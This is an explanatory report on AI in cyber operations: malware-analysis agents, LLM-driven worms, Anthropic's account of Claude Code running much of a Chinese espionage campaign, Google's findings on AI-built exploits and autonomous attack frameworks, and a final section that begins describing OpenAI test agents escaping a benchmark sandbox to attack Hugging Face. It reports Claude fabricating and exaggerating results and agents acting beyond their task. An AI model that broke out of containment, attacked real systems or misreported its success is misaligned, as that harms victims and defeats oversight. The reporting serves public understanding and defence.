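Defenders also use language models to analyse malware. A security company may receive a file of unknown origin and have to decide whether it is safe. Experts do this by reverse engineering, which is slow and tiring. It is also hard to automate because no simple test can confirm the answer, whereas a grading program can check whether an exploit has fetched a secret file. For example, a program that hides its own workings may be malware or a commercial product protecting itself from copying, and only expert judgement can settle which it is.

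In August 2025 Microsoft introduced Project Ire, an AI agent that identifies malware. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that Ire uses standard tools to turn a compiled program into more readable code. It then examines the important functions one at a time, records the evidence for each finding and gives a verdict. A second component checks the claims in Ire's report against that evidence, and people can review the record afterwards.

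Microsoft reports results for Ire on a public collection of Windows drivers, the small programs that let Windows work with hardware. Of the drivers Ire flagged as malicious, 98 percent were malicious (its precision). Ire caught 83 percent of all the malicious drivers (its recall) and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones.

The second, much harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated systems could classify, all created after Ire's language models were trained. Precision was still 89 percent, so a warning from Ire deserved to be taken seriously, but recall fell to 26 percent, and Ire flagged 4 percent of the harmless files. These rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious, and that Ire caught just under 600 of them and missed about 1,600. About half of the files it cleared were therefore malware, so a clean verdict on one of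 these files was almost no evidence that it was safe.

Ire was still useful on the hard files, because each would otherwise have waited for a human expert. Microsoft also says Ire was the first of its reverse engineers, human or machine, to make a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking one particular piece of malware used by an advanced hacking group.

On 28 May 2026, Microsoft researchers gave Ire a file that only one of 72 scanners on VirusTotal had flagged. *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* reports that Ire, with no background information, called the file malicious and described its behaviour in detail. A week later, seven of 70 scanners flagged it. The researchers had picked the file because it resembled LOTUSLITE, a malware family that another security firm had already described. The case shows that Ire can detect a file that most scanners miss, but one selected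 success cannot show whether its recall has improved.

The LOTUSLITE file also contained text that might have misled the agent. One function's name suggested that it interfered with network traffic, but it actually made the malware start again after the user logged in. Ire flagged the name as suspicious but did not report that the malware intercepted traffic. Elsewhere, the file named a hacking group, Mustang Panda, as its author. Microsoft drew no conclusion from this because the text could be a boast or a deliberate plant, and it warned that such text can bias an AI's verdict. FRUITSHELL shows that attackers have already tried to mislead AI analysis.

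Newer academic tests try to find out whether models understand the programs they examine. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from two hacking competitions. A solver normally proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. For one competition, the models could sometimes produce this text from the puzzle's description alone, so they must have remembered published solutions. There was little sign of this for the other competition, and most correct answers stayed correct after superficial changes to the puzzles. The researchers conclude that the models combine real analysis with memory, so a score on old puzzles can exaggerate how well a model would handle a new file.

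*Malaika* (2026) tests whether AI can identify Android malware and explain what it does. It compares a specialised system with general coding agents, including Claude Code, on 230 malicious apps and 25 harmless ones. A system that called every app malicious would be right 90 percent of the time, and 25 harmless apps are too few to measure false alarms well. The evaluation therefore also grades the quality of each written explanation. A language model does the grading, so it could favour a convincing but wrong explanation.

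Attackers also benefit from models that can read unfamiliar code. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a Chinese group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to fix the group's code and tried to build an AI tool for auditing other people's code. Gemini refused UNC795's requests for capabilities that broke Google's rules. Hackers probably from APT41, another Chinese group, gave Gemini the documentation of public hacking tools and asked how to use them. By May, Google had also seen the group UNC2814 ask Gemini to look for flaws in router software. Google does not report how often Gemini's answers were right.

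### Self-spreading programs that use a language model

A conventional worm usually depends on one or a few known weaknesses, so defenders can stop it by patching them. For example, WannaCry could not infect a computer that had Microsoft's patch. A worm that used a language model to look for a different weakness on each machine would be harder to stop, because no single patch would protect every machine.

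Researchers have built several such programs in laboratories. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes an early one, Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants and could steal personal information from messages and send spam. Its makers tested it only in a controlled environment, never on a public email assistant. It worked only if victims used an AI email assistant, so ordinary computers were not at risk.

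In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and the security company CleverHans demonstrated a more general worm. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* reports that it found and exploited vulnerabilities on different kinds of devices and moved across a network without human direction. The worm used a model that anyone can download, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account. The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call", but other experts were less alarmed. The experiment shows that such a worm is possible, but not how far one would spread on the internet, among computers that its makers had not set up for the test.

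Language models need a lot of computing power, but such a worm may still be able to run on small devices. Anthropic researchers reported in October that a program had divided itself among 15 Android TV boxes, using a little of each one's power. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Worms* that Anthropic considers household devices such as smart TVs especially vulnerable because their owners and makers patch them less often. Mousicos credits Anthropic with first identifying the threat, but the Toronto worm was already public in June.

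PROMPTFLUX is the closest known attempt by a suspected criminal to build malware that spreads itself with the help of an AI model. It was designed to copy itself to USB sticks and shared network folders, and to have Gemini rewrite its code. But the copying did not depend on Gemini, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim. LAMEHUG reached real targets, but the attackers sent it by email and nobody has reported it copying itself.

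Anthropic described AI worms in October as "months away", which implies that it knew of none outside a laboratory at the time. One could have existed undetected, or somebody could have released one since.

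## State espionage with AI agents: the campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its coding assistant, Claude Code, to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. According to the company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model surveyed networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, and sorted the stolen data, while people supervised. The malware known at the time that called AI models used them for narrow tasks, such as writing a command.

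Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that studies dangerous uses of its models, told Congress under oath that December that one of its automated systems for spotting suspicious use had raised an alert, and that staff had immediately begun to investigate (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the next ten days, staff banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some of the attackers' accounts may therefore have stayed active for part of that time.

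### About 30 targets and a handful of breaches

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of breaches but did not give the exact number or name the victims. Some press coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, reported that Anthropic had claimed the group breached at least 30 organisations.

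The attackers breached organisations including technology companies and government agencies. At one technology company, they had Claude search internal databases for proprietary information and rank what it found by its value to an intelligence service. Elsewhere they took login details and sensitive operational data. Anthropic does not say how much they stole or what the breaches cost the victims. It found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. If so, the spying may have continued after Anthropic closed the accounts, because closing them would not remove intruders from the victims' networks.

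Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese government sponsored the group. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the attackers used to hide their activity, and targets that matched China's known interests. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, stopping for lunch and public holidays. Anyone could imitate those hours, so the technical evidence matters more, but Anthropic has not published it. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

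### How much of the work the agent did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of the intrusions. It based this on the number and pace of requests, which at the peak ran to several per second, faster than any person could work. (The company first announced thousands of requests per second and corrected the error the next day.)

People made the most important decisions. They picked the targets, and they had to approve the move from examining a network to attacking it. They also decided whether the agent could use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to copy out and keep. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

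The full report gives two examples of how Claude and the human operator divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on the review. People contributed only 3 to 5 percent of the working time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20 percent of the effort that Anthropic attributes to them. Anthropic must be measuring something other than time, or averaging in stages that needed more supervision, but it does not explain which.

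Anthropic also describes the AI's overall share of the work in different ways. The figure is 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the full report, of the whole campaign in the shorter announcement, and of the campaign's tasks in Graham's testimony. None of these seems to include building the software that coordinated the agents. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the operation and that people had done it.

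The saving in staff may be a more useful estimate. Klein thought one operator could manage work that would otherwise have taken about ten people. The attackers gained speed and scale from this, but not new abilities. They relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Graham said they used no fundamentally new techniques.

Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that needed no supervision could have continued overnight, so this pattern suggests that the work often had to wait for a person.

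### Invented results

Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed.

Language models make similar mistakes in ordinary use, but in an intrusion each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose an agent wrongly reports that it has an administrator's password. A supervisor who tests the password can catch the error in a few minutes, but an unsupervised agent may spend hours on a plan that requires access it does not have. Every failed login also gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. The agent may then present public information from the victim's website as secret.

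Some of these errors are easy to catch, such as a password that doesn't work. Judging whether a document is secret or valuable is harder and may take someone who knows the subject. The operators had to check everything Claude claimed, so using it saved them less time. Anthropic concluded that invented results remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But it published no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the operators had to discard a few of Claude's claims or most of them. It also didn't say how many intrusions failed because of such errors.

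### The critics' objections

Many security researchers were unconvinced, most often complaining that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing defences could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack noted that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had published such indicators in its report on another group that used language models and had suspected links to China.

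Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. According to Graham, the recipients included rival AI companies. This helped the recipients, but a chemical manufacturer outside these arrangements still had no way to check its own network, and independent researchers could not check Anthropic's account.

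Others doubted that the agent had done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get such reliable help from models that often frustrate other users. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign, but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. Her objection is harder to answer, because hackers have automated parts of their work for decades. Even if people did only a tenth of the work in this campaign, some of the rest may not have needed AI.

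Anthropic invited some of this criticism with its own wording. It had announced a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", but within days Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security, which called Graham to testify, used a more cautious description that fits the evidence better. In *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), it called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

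Anthropic also had a conflict of interest, because it was reporting on its own product. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published models of that kind, so LeCun had an interest in the matter too. Anthropic's report advertised how capable its model was, although the company also had to admit that its safeguards had failed. Anthropic used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already favoured. Graham told Congress that the restrictions had held China back, so the hackers had needed an American model, and Anthropic had therefore been able to catch them.

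Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose an American service that was likely to detect them, and suggested they wanted publicity. Graham's explanation that the hackers used Claude because it was better requires fewer assumptions. It also fits later cases in which criminals and spies from several countries used Claude without any obvious wish to be caught.

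### What later evidence has settled

Attackers can clearly get AI agents to do much of the work of an intrusion. Some of the best evidence comes from the security firm TrendAI, which in October 2026 analysed files on three servers that attackers had left exposed (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). One server contained a platform that divided an attack among 44 AI agents. The platform had checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, including at least 16 in Japan, and had produced a report on each in the same format. TrendAI had the attackers' own logs and command histories, so its findings do not depend on an AI company's account of its product.

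The activity on the other two servers was less automated. On one, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool development. On the other, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI does not know which models any of the attackers used, and The Hacker News does not report a link to a government.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the data to be taken. Some systems needed less attention than GTG-1002's apparently did. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers had agents that kept looking for vulnerabilities and collecting information while the hackers were away.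 This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint. Self-interest remains a concern because the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as WDBO reported.

Invented results have not prevented unattended attacks altogether, as the fully automated operation that Google reported in November 2026 shows.

These later cases make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible but do not confirm its details. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent is still based on the company's reading of its own logs.

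### Other groups linked to states

The most damaging state-linked operation in Anthropic's September report is GTG-20006, which the company links to Russia. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI did much of the work, including preparing phishing emails, organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and rewriting the group's malware when security products detected it.

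The hackers copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. To reach people connected with Ukraine, they also broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels, and they diverted other guests' traffic to their servers as well. People in charge of the operation had chosen to go through the hotels, so this harm to bystanders was foreseeable and did not result from an agent acting on its own.

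GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose agents worked while their operators were away, is harder to classify. It targeted about 50 organisations and took students' personal data from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Anthropic calls this espionage and says that some of the material matched the priorities of a state intelligence service. But two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive security. Anthropic does not say that a government directed them. It warns that a sophisticated operation is no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind it, because AI lets small groups do work that used to take a large team.

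Google's findings for 2026 mostly concern preparation for attacks. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known vulnerabilities and test proofs of concept. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. The China-linked group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a network of devices for disguising where attacks come from.

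Google also saw a suspected Chinese group use AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real, with little human oversight. This resembles the early stages of the GTG-1002 campaign, but Google does not say whether either target was breached. Google still found that attackers, like other users, mostly used language models for research and troubleshooting.

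### Britain and the United States

In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, the commander of Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, confirmed that Britain was conducting offensive cyber operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) reports him saying that these states must understand that their own operations will have consequences. A Ukrainian report of the same interview, InternetUA's *Британія проводить наступальні кібероперації проти Росії, Китаю, Ірану та КНДР* (2026), adds that Magowan claimed successes but could not give details. He spoke of analysing an opponent's network and achieving an effect inside it. None of the remarks in either report concerns AI in British operations.

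Much of the public evidence about American operations predates today's AI agents. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Newsweek that few people could doubt American abilities after the sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme and the disclosures by Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor. Both became public without the government's consent, and neither shows how the United States uses AI now. Graham, whose company sells to the government, told Congress that leadership in AI would probably bring the country major advances in cyber, military and intelligence work, but this forecast did not describe any operation.

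### Why the public record is lopsided

Known cases of states using AI for hacking overwhelmingly involve countries hostile to the United States. Even TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, a study devoted to the subject, covers only China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. These countries do conduct many attacks, but the pattern also depends on who publishes the evidence.

Anthropic and Google are American companies, and their threat reports cover people who break their rules. A Chinese intelligence service that deceives Anthropic to use Claude clearly belongs in such a report. An American agency would more likely be a customer, and Graham told Congress that US government agencies already use Claude. If an American agency used a model in an authorised operation, the company might not regard that as misuse. Even if it did, secrecy rules could prevent the company from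 publishing anything.

Companies sometimes report on other actors. Anthropic's September report also covers commercial spyware vendors and a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties. In May, Google listed Saudi Arabia, an American partner, among the countries whose propagandists used its AI tools. But these cases involve private individuals and companies, or propaganda, so they do little to balance the record on hacking by states.

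Governments have their own reasons to keep cyber operations secret. If Britain disclosed that it had used an AI agent against a Russian network, Russian defenders would know what to look for, and Russia might retaliate. An operation usually becomes public when the victim, a security firm or an insider exposes it, as happened with Stuxnet. The lack of known American and British cases is therefore not evidence that the two countries use AI less than their opponents do.

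The record probably also omits much of what the opponents do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other suppliers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because its operators used a service that Anthropic monitored. A group that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no record with an AI company, and investigators would have to rely on traces in the victims' networks or on a mistake like the exposed servers that TrendAI found.

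## AI-built exploits in real attacks: Google's findings of 2026

Google monitors the use of its own Gemini models, and its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins at other organisations, whichever company's AI the intruders used. Google's Threat Intelligence Group published reports on attackers' use of AI in May, September and November 2026, and the main case in each successive report involved less human work.

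### May: a zero-day meant for mass use

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Prominent criminals had teamed up to attack many victims at once. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password (often a code sent to a phone), in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The criminals would still have needed a valid password for each system, but stolen passwords are common, and two-factor authentication is meant to stop attackers from using them.

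Google found the exploit before the campaign began and worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan. It says only that this "may have prevented its use". It does not name the criminals or the tool, and it documents no victims.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, but its evidence is much stronger for the writing. The invented severity score is the strongest clue in the script's style. The flaw was still secret, so nobody could have looked up a score, and a criminal has little reason to grade a private exploit.

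None of this shows who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the script. Google bases its argument about who found it on the type of flaw. The developer had built in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the program's own security rule. Tools that look for crashes miss such mistakes because the program runs normally, whereas language models are increasingly good at spotting code that contradicts its developer's intentions. A model could therefore have found this flaw, but so could a careful human reviewer. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) called it the "first confirmed case", which is more than Google had claimed.

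### September: thousands of passwords and keys in six hours

The main case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 8 September took place in the second quarter of the year. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used an AI coding chatbot there to set up a group of agents. The agents scanned other systems for weaknesses and collected thousands of login credentials belonging to third parties. They handled errors as they came up, without waiting for a person.

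The attacker supplied a prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents, and chose what to steal. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours, but accounts differ on what that time includes. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the cloud break-in, while CyberInsider counts only building and launching the operation. The attacker had also prepared the instructions in advance, which may have taken much longer than six hours.

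Google has stronger evidence here than in May, because Mandiant investigated the intrusion itself. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers considered the techniques familiar but the campaign important for its speed and autonomy. Criminals had already stolen credentials on a similar scale with more human direction. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed AI assisted mass exploitation and credential harvesting* (2026) describes a long-running operation, made public in April, whose operator scanned the internet for victims and used AI to collect and sort the resulting data. Keys to AI services were the largest category of stolen credentials.

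The damage from the six-hour campaign is hard to estimate. An attacker may use a stolen password to empty an account, or the owner may change it first, and coverage of Google's report gives no figure for later losses. Some attackers use stolen access to obtain computing power. SiliconANGLE describes one who used an exposed key in April to rent costly AI hardware at the victim's expense.

### November: exploit_agent

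On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system it calls exploit_agent. According to Loupia (2026), in *Google a repéré des pirates*, Google found the system on an unprotected server where attackers had left it. The system compared widely used software before and after each patch, inferred which flaw the patch had repaired, wrote an exploit and ran it. Anthropic's models had done the first steps in the laboratory in June, but exploit_agent also attacked real websites.

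Google said attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". According to Otto, exploit_agent started from published patches, so the flaws it discovered were N-days. In September, CyberInsider reported that Google had not seen anyone run an automated system that both found zero-days and exploited them against real targets. The published descriptions of exploit_agent don't show that this has changed. SiliconANGLE reported the September statement more broadly, saying Google had seen no fully autonomous attack systems in use. By that account, Google went from seeing no such systems to reporting one within ten weeks.

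Reports also differ on how much people were involved. Otto writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, while Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, describes "limited" human intervention. People had certainly built the system and given it access to several AI models. An abandoned server can show that software was able to run unattended, and leftover data can show that somebody used it, but neither can easily prove that nobody was watching. Google's analysts "believe" this was the first such attack, and the evidence doesn't support much more certainty than that.

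Victim data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Neither Otto nor Lazzaroni says how many sites the attackers entered or what the owners lost. Investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a victim's network and installing webshells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted webshells left by other attackers, so the operators evidently expected that rivals had already broken into some targets.

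Loupia writes that the attackers handed the AI all the work on the websites. They were less careful with their own server. The system also left many traces for investigators, and Otto reports that such tools trade stealth for speed.

### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

Few attackers need to build such a system themselves. Security specialists publish frameworks that connect AI models to standard hacking tools so that organisations can test their own networks. Criminals also download these frameworks, and Google saw attackers use two of them against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia.

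The best-documented case is ARTEX, which a developer published in July 2026 for authorised testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, reports that attackers were using it by August at the latest. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents turn it into commands. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. ARTEX has no model of its own and works with models from many companies. Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common in the attackers' installations that researchers examined.

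This is also the case with the clearest record of harm. Attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions took the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another attack, they broke into a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, this "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of the service's customers. The copy of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. An attempted sign-in may fail, so the number of customers whose data was exposed could be far below 2,250.

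Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that the developer took ARTEX offline on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version existed. In early November the FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427 over nearly six months, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some panels belong to researchers and red teams, so neither figure is a count of attackers, but people kept installing ARTEX after the original was withdrawn.

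Attackers also abused CyberStrikeAI, the tool with 44 agents that TrendAI found on an attacker's server. Its owner, the security company ThreatBook, later discontinued the open-source version, but independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

In a second notice, on 5 December, the FBI extended its warning to all such frameworks. ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the notice names no victims and gives no incident count. If the FBI is right about most attackers, exploit_agent was an exception in November.

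### What Palo Alto Networks saw

Eight days after Google's November report, the American security company Palo Alto Networks published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026). It describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions on several kinds of system. The agents relied on standard tools and left distinctive traces, much as Google had found in its September and November cases.

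In an earlier case from Unit 42, the company's research team, an agent searched for vulnerabilities, downloaded published exploits and tried them on its targets, whereas exploit_agent, in Google's case, wrote its own. The agent also exposed its operator by accidentally making its working files available over the internet, where the researchers could read its session logs.

Two companies with different clients have reached similar conclusions, which makes the basic account more believable. But both benefit if customers believe that attacks now move too fast for human defenders. Mandiant sells investigations and threat intelligence, and Palo Alto Networks lists more than a dozen of its own products and services beside its findings. That commercial interest is a reason to trust their descriptions of particular servers and logs more than their broader judgements, such as Google's statement that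 a "critical inflection point" has arrived.

Many of these cases also became known because somebody was careless. The exploit_agent server was unprotected, Unit 42's agent published its own files, and Google's September report described another exposed server, which had a system for organising more than 23,800 stolen credentials. More careful attackers may use quieter agents or supervise them more closely, and researchers would be less likely to learn of their attacks.

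### Why did the number of zero-days rise?

If AI is helping attackers find unknown flaws, the number of zero-days used in attacks should increase, and in 2026 it did. The yearly totals below come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's analysts, except for the 2026 figures, which come from Google's November report, as given by Otto.

| Period | Zero-days exploited | Average per month |
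|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 78 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 90 | 7.5 |
| Earlier in 2026 | not given | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 | 22 |

The August figure is nearly three times the monthly average for 2025. But it covers only one month, and one attacker can use several zero-days in the same campaign, so monthly counts vary more than they would if each case were independent. The report may also include the figure because it was unusually high.

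Defenders' work could account for part of the rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. When a maker learns of a flaw, its staff and outside analysts can check old records for signs that someone has already used it, so more disclosures give them more chances to recognise past attacks. Tarre (2026), in *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*, notes that Google counts only the cases it has tracked and that its figures may change as old incidents come to light, so the August figure could still grow.

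In Tarre's account, Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the maker releases a patch, even if the maker already knows about it. The number of known but unpatched flaws grew quickly in 2026. In November, Anthropic alone was waiting for fixes to more than 4,000 reported flaws. If attackers independently find and exploit some of them, the zero-day count rises even though the makers already knew about the flaws.

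Google itself had favoured a different explanation in September. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on the 30th, reported that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig quotes Google's conclusion that the increase came from the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google's analysts thought attackers might be using AI mainly to study patches and published proofs of concept, because this is easier than finding new flaws.

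In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent working for defenders, made by Hacktron AI, found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure in February, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were doing the same. They stole data and installed malware, including programs that use a victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. The agent did what its makers wanted, but its discovery also gave attackers a flaw to exploit against anyone who was slow to patch.

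The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Seven months at 11 zero-days each and one at 22 add up to 99, or about 70 percent of the 141 exploited flaws. In 2025 the share was 90 of 127, or 71 percent. If the counts are comparable, zero-days increased about as fast as exploited flaws overall, which makes it doubtful that N-days drove the rise. This is only a rough check, because the averages are rounded and the counts may follow different rules.

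Google has published detailed reasons to believe that AI helped build one zero-day exploit, the one from May. AI probably contributed to others, given what models can do in laboratory tests, but a monthly total cannot show how many.

### The faulty exploits of October

On 21 October the developers of PHP, software that runs about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two serious vulnerabilities. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024 but found no way to exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built working exploits.

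Hundreds of purported exploits by other people appeared within days of the fixes. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Others worked only in a laboratory or on servers with unusual settings, because a standard defence blocked them on ordinary servers. But VulnCheck built an exploit that overcame this defence, so McIntyre and others warned that the defence would not protect unpatched servers for long.

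By 23 October dozens of experts had told Greig that no attempt had succeeded. The day before, the internet-scanning company Censys had counted about a million PHP services with the fix and more than 41 million without it, so patching cannot explain the failures. Most websites were safe in those first days because the exploits were bad. A week later Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacking had largely not happened.

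Faulty exploits still cause trouble because they make it hard to tell whether attacks are succeeding. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report. Amazon found attempts dating from 17 October, before the flaws were public. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, said that companies were using the word "exploitation" for both careful attacks on chosen targets and mass attempts with code that did not work. The evidence he had seen fitted the second. An organisation that counts every attempt as an attack will report a huge increase once anyone can ask a chatbot for an exploit, even if hardly any attempts succeed.

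But an attacker who automates a hundred bad exploits loses little when they fail. People were already scanning the internet for vulnerable PHP servers in October, and Hutchins thought several groups probably had lists of targets ready for the first exploit that worked.

### Victims nobody chose

The term "collateral damage" does not fit these campaigns well, because some of the operators seem willing to attack anyone. A system like exploit_agent starts with a patch for a widely used program, so any website still running the old version is a possible victim. A school and a broadcaster may both be exposed because they put off the same update, even though they have nothing in common that would interest a spy. WannaCry's creators were similarly indifferent to whom they hit, but their worm could not move on to the next patch, as a system that writes new exploits can.

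Automated attacks also affect people who have no connection with the vulnerable software. The six-hour campaign ran from an organisation's cloud account and used its internet addresses, so that organisation appeared to be the source of the attacks. The people whose credentials the agents took may never have heard of the organisations they were stolen from. Customers of ConnectWise's backup service could patch all their own systems and still face attempted logins after someone broke into their supplier. In October, some of the attackers who tried to exploit the PHP flaws wanted to add servers to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that flood other people's websites with traffic until they fail.

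A failed attack can also do damage. A poor exploit may crash a website that the attacker wanted to take over. Precautions can also cause disruption. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the PHP fixes. People who needed those sites lost access, although no attack had succeeded.

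The norms on targeting and automation that Adams and colleagues proposed for states would rule out most of this, but criminals have no reason to follow them. Even without such rules, attacks that need human approval are somewhat safer than attacks that software approves itself. A person approving each break-in might notice that the next server belongs to a hospital and leave it alone, if only to avoid police attention.

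## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and attacked real companies, and OpenAI took about a week to find out.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release. Agents running on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

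### The course of the attack

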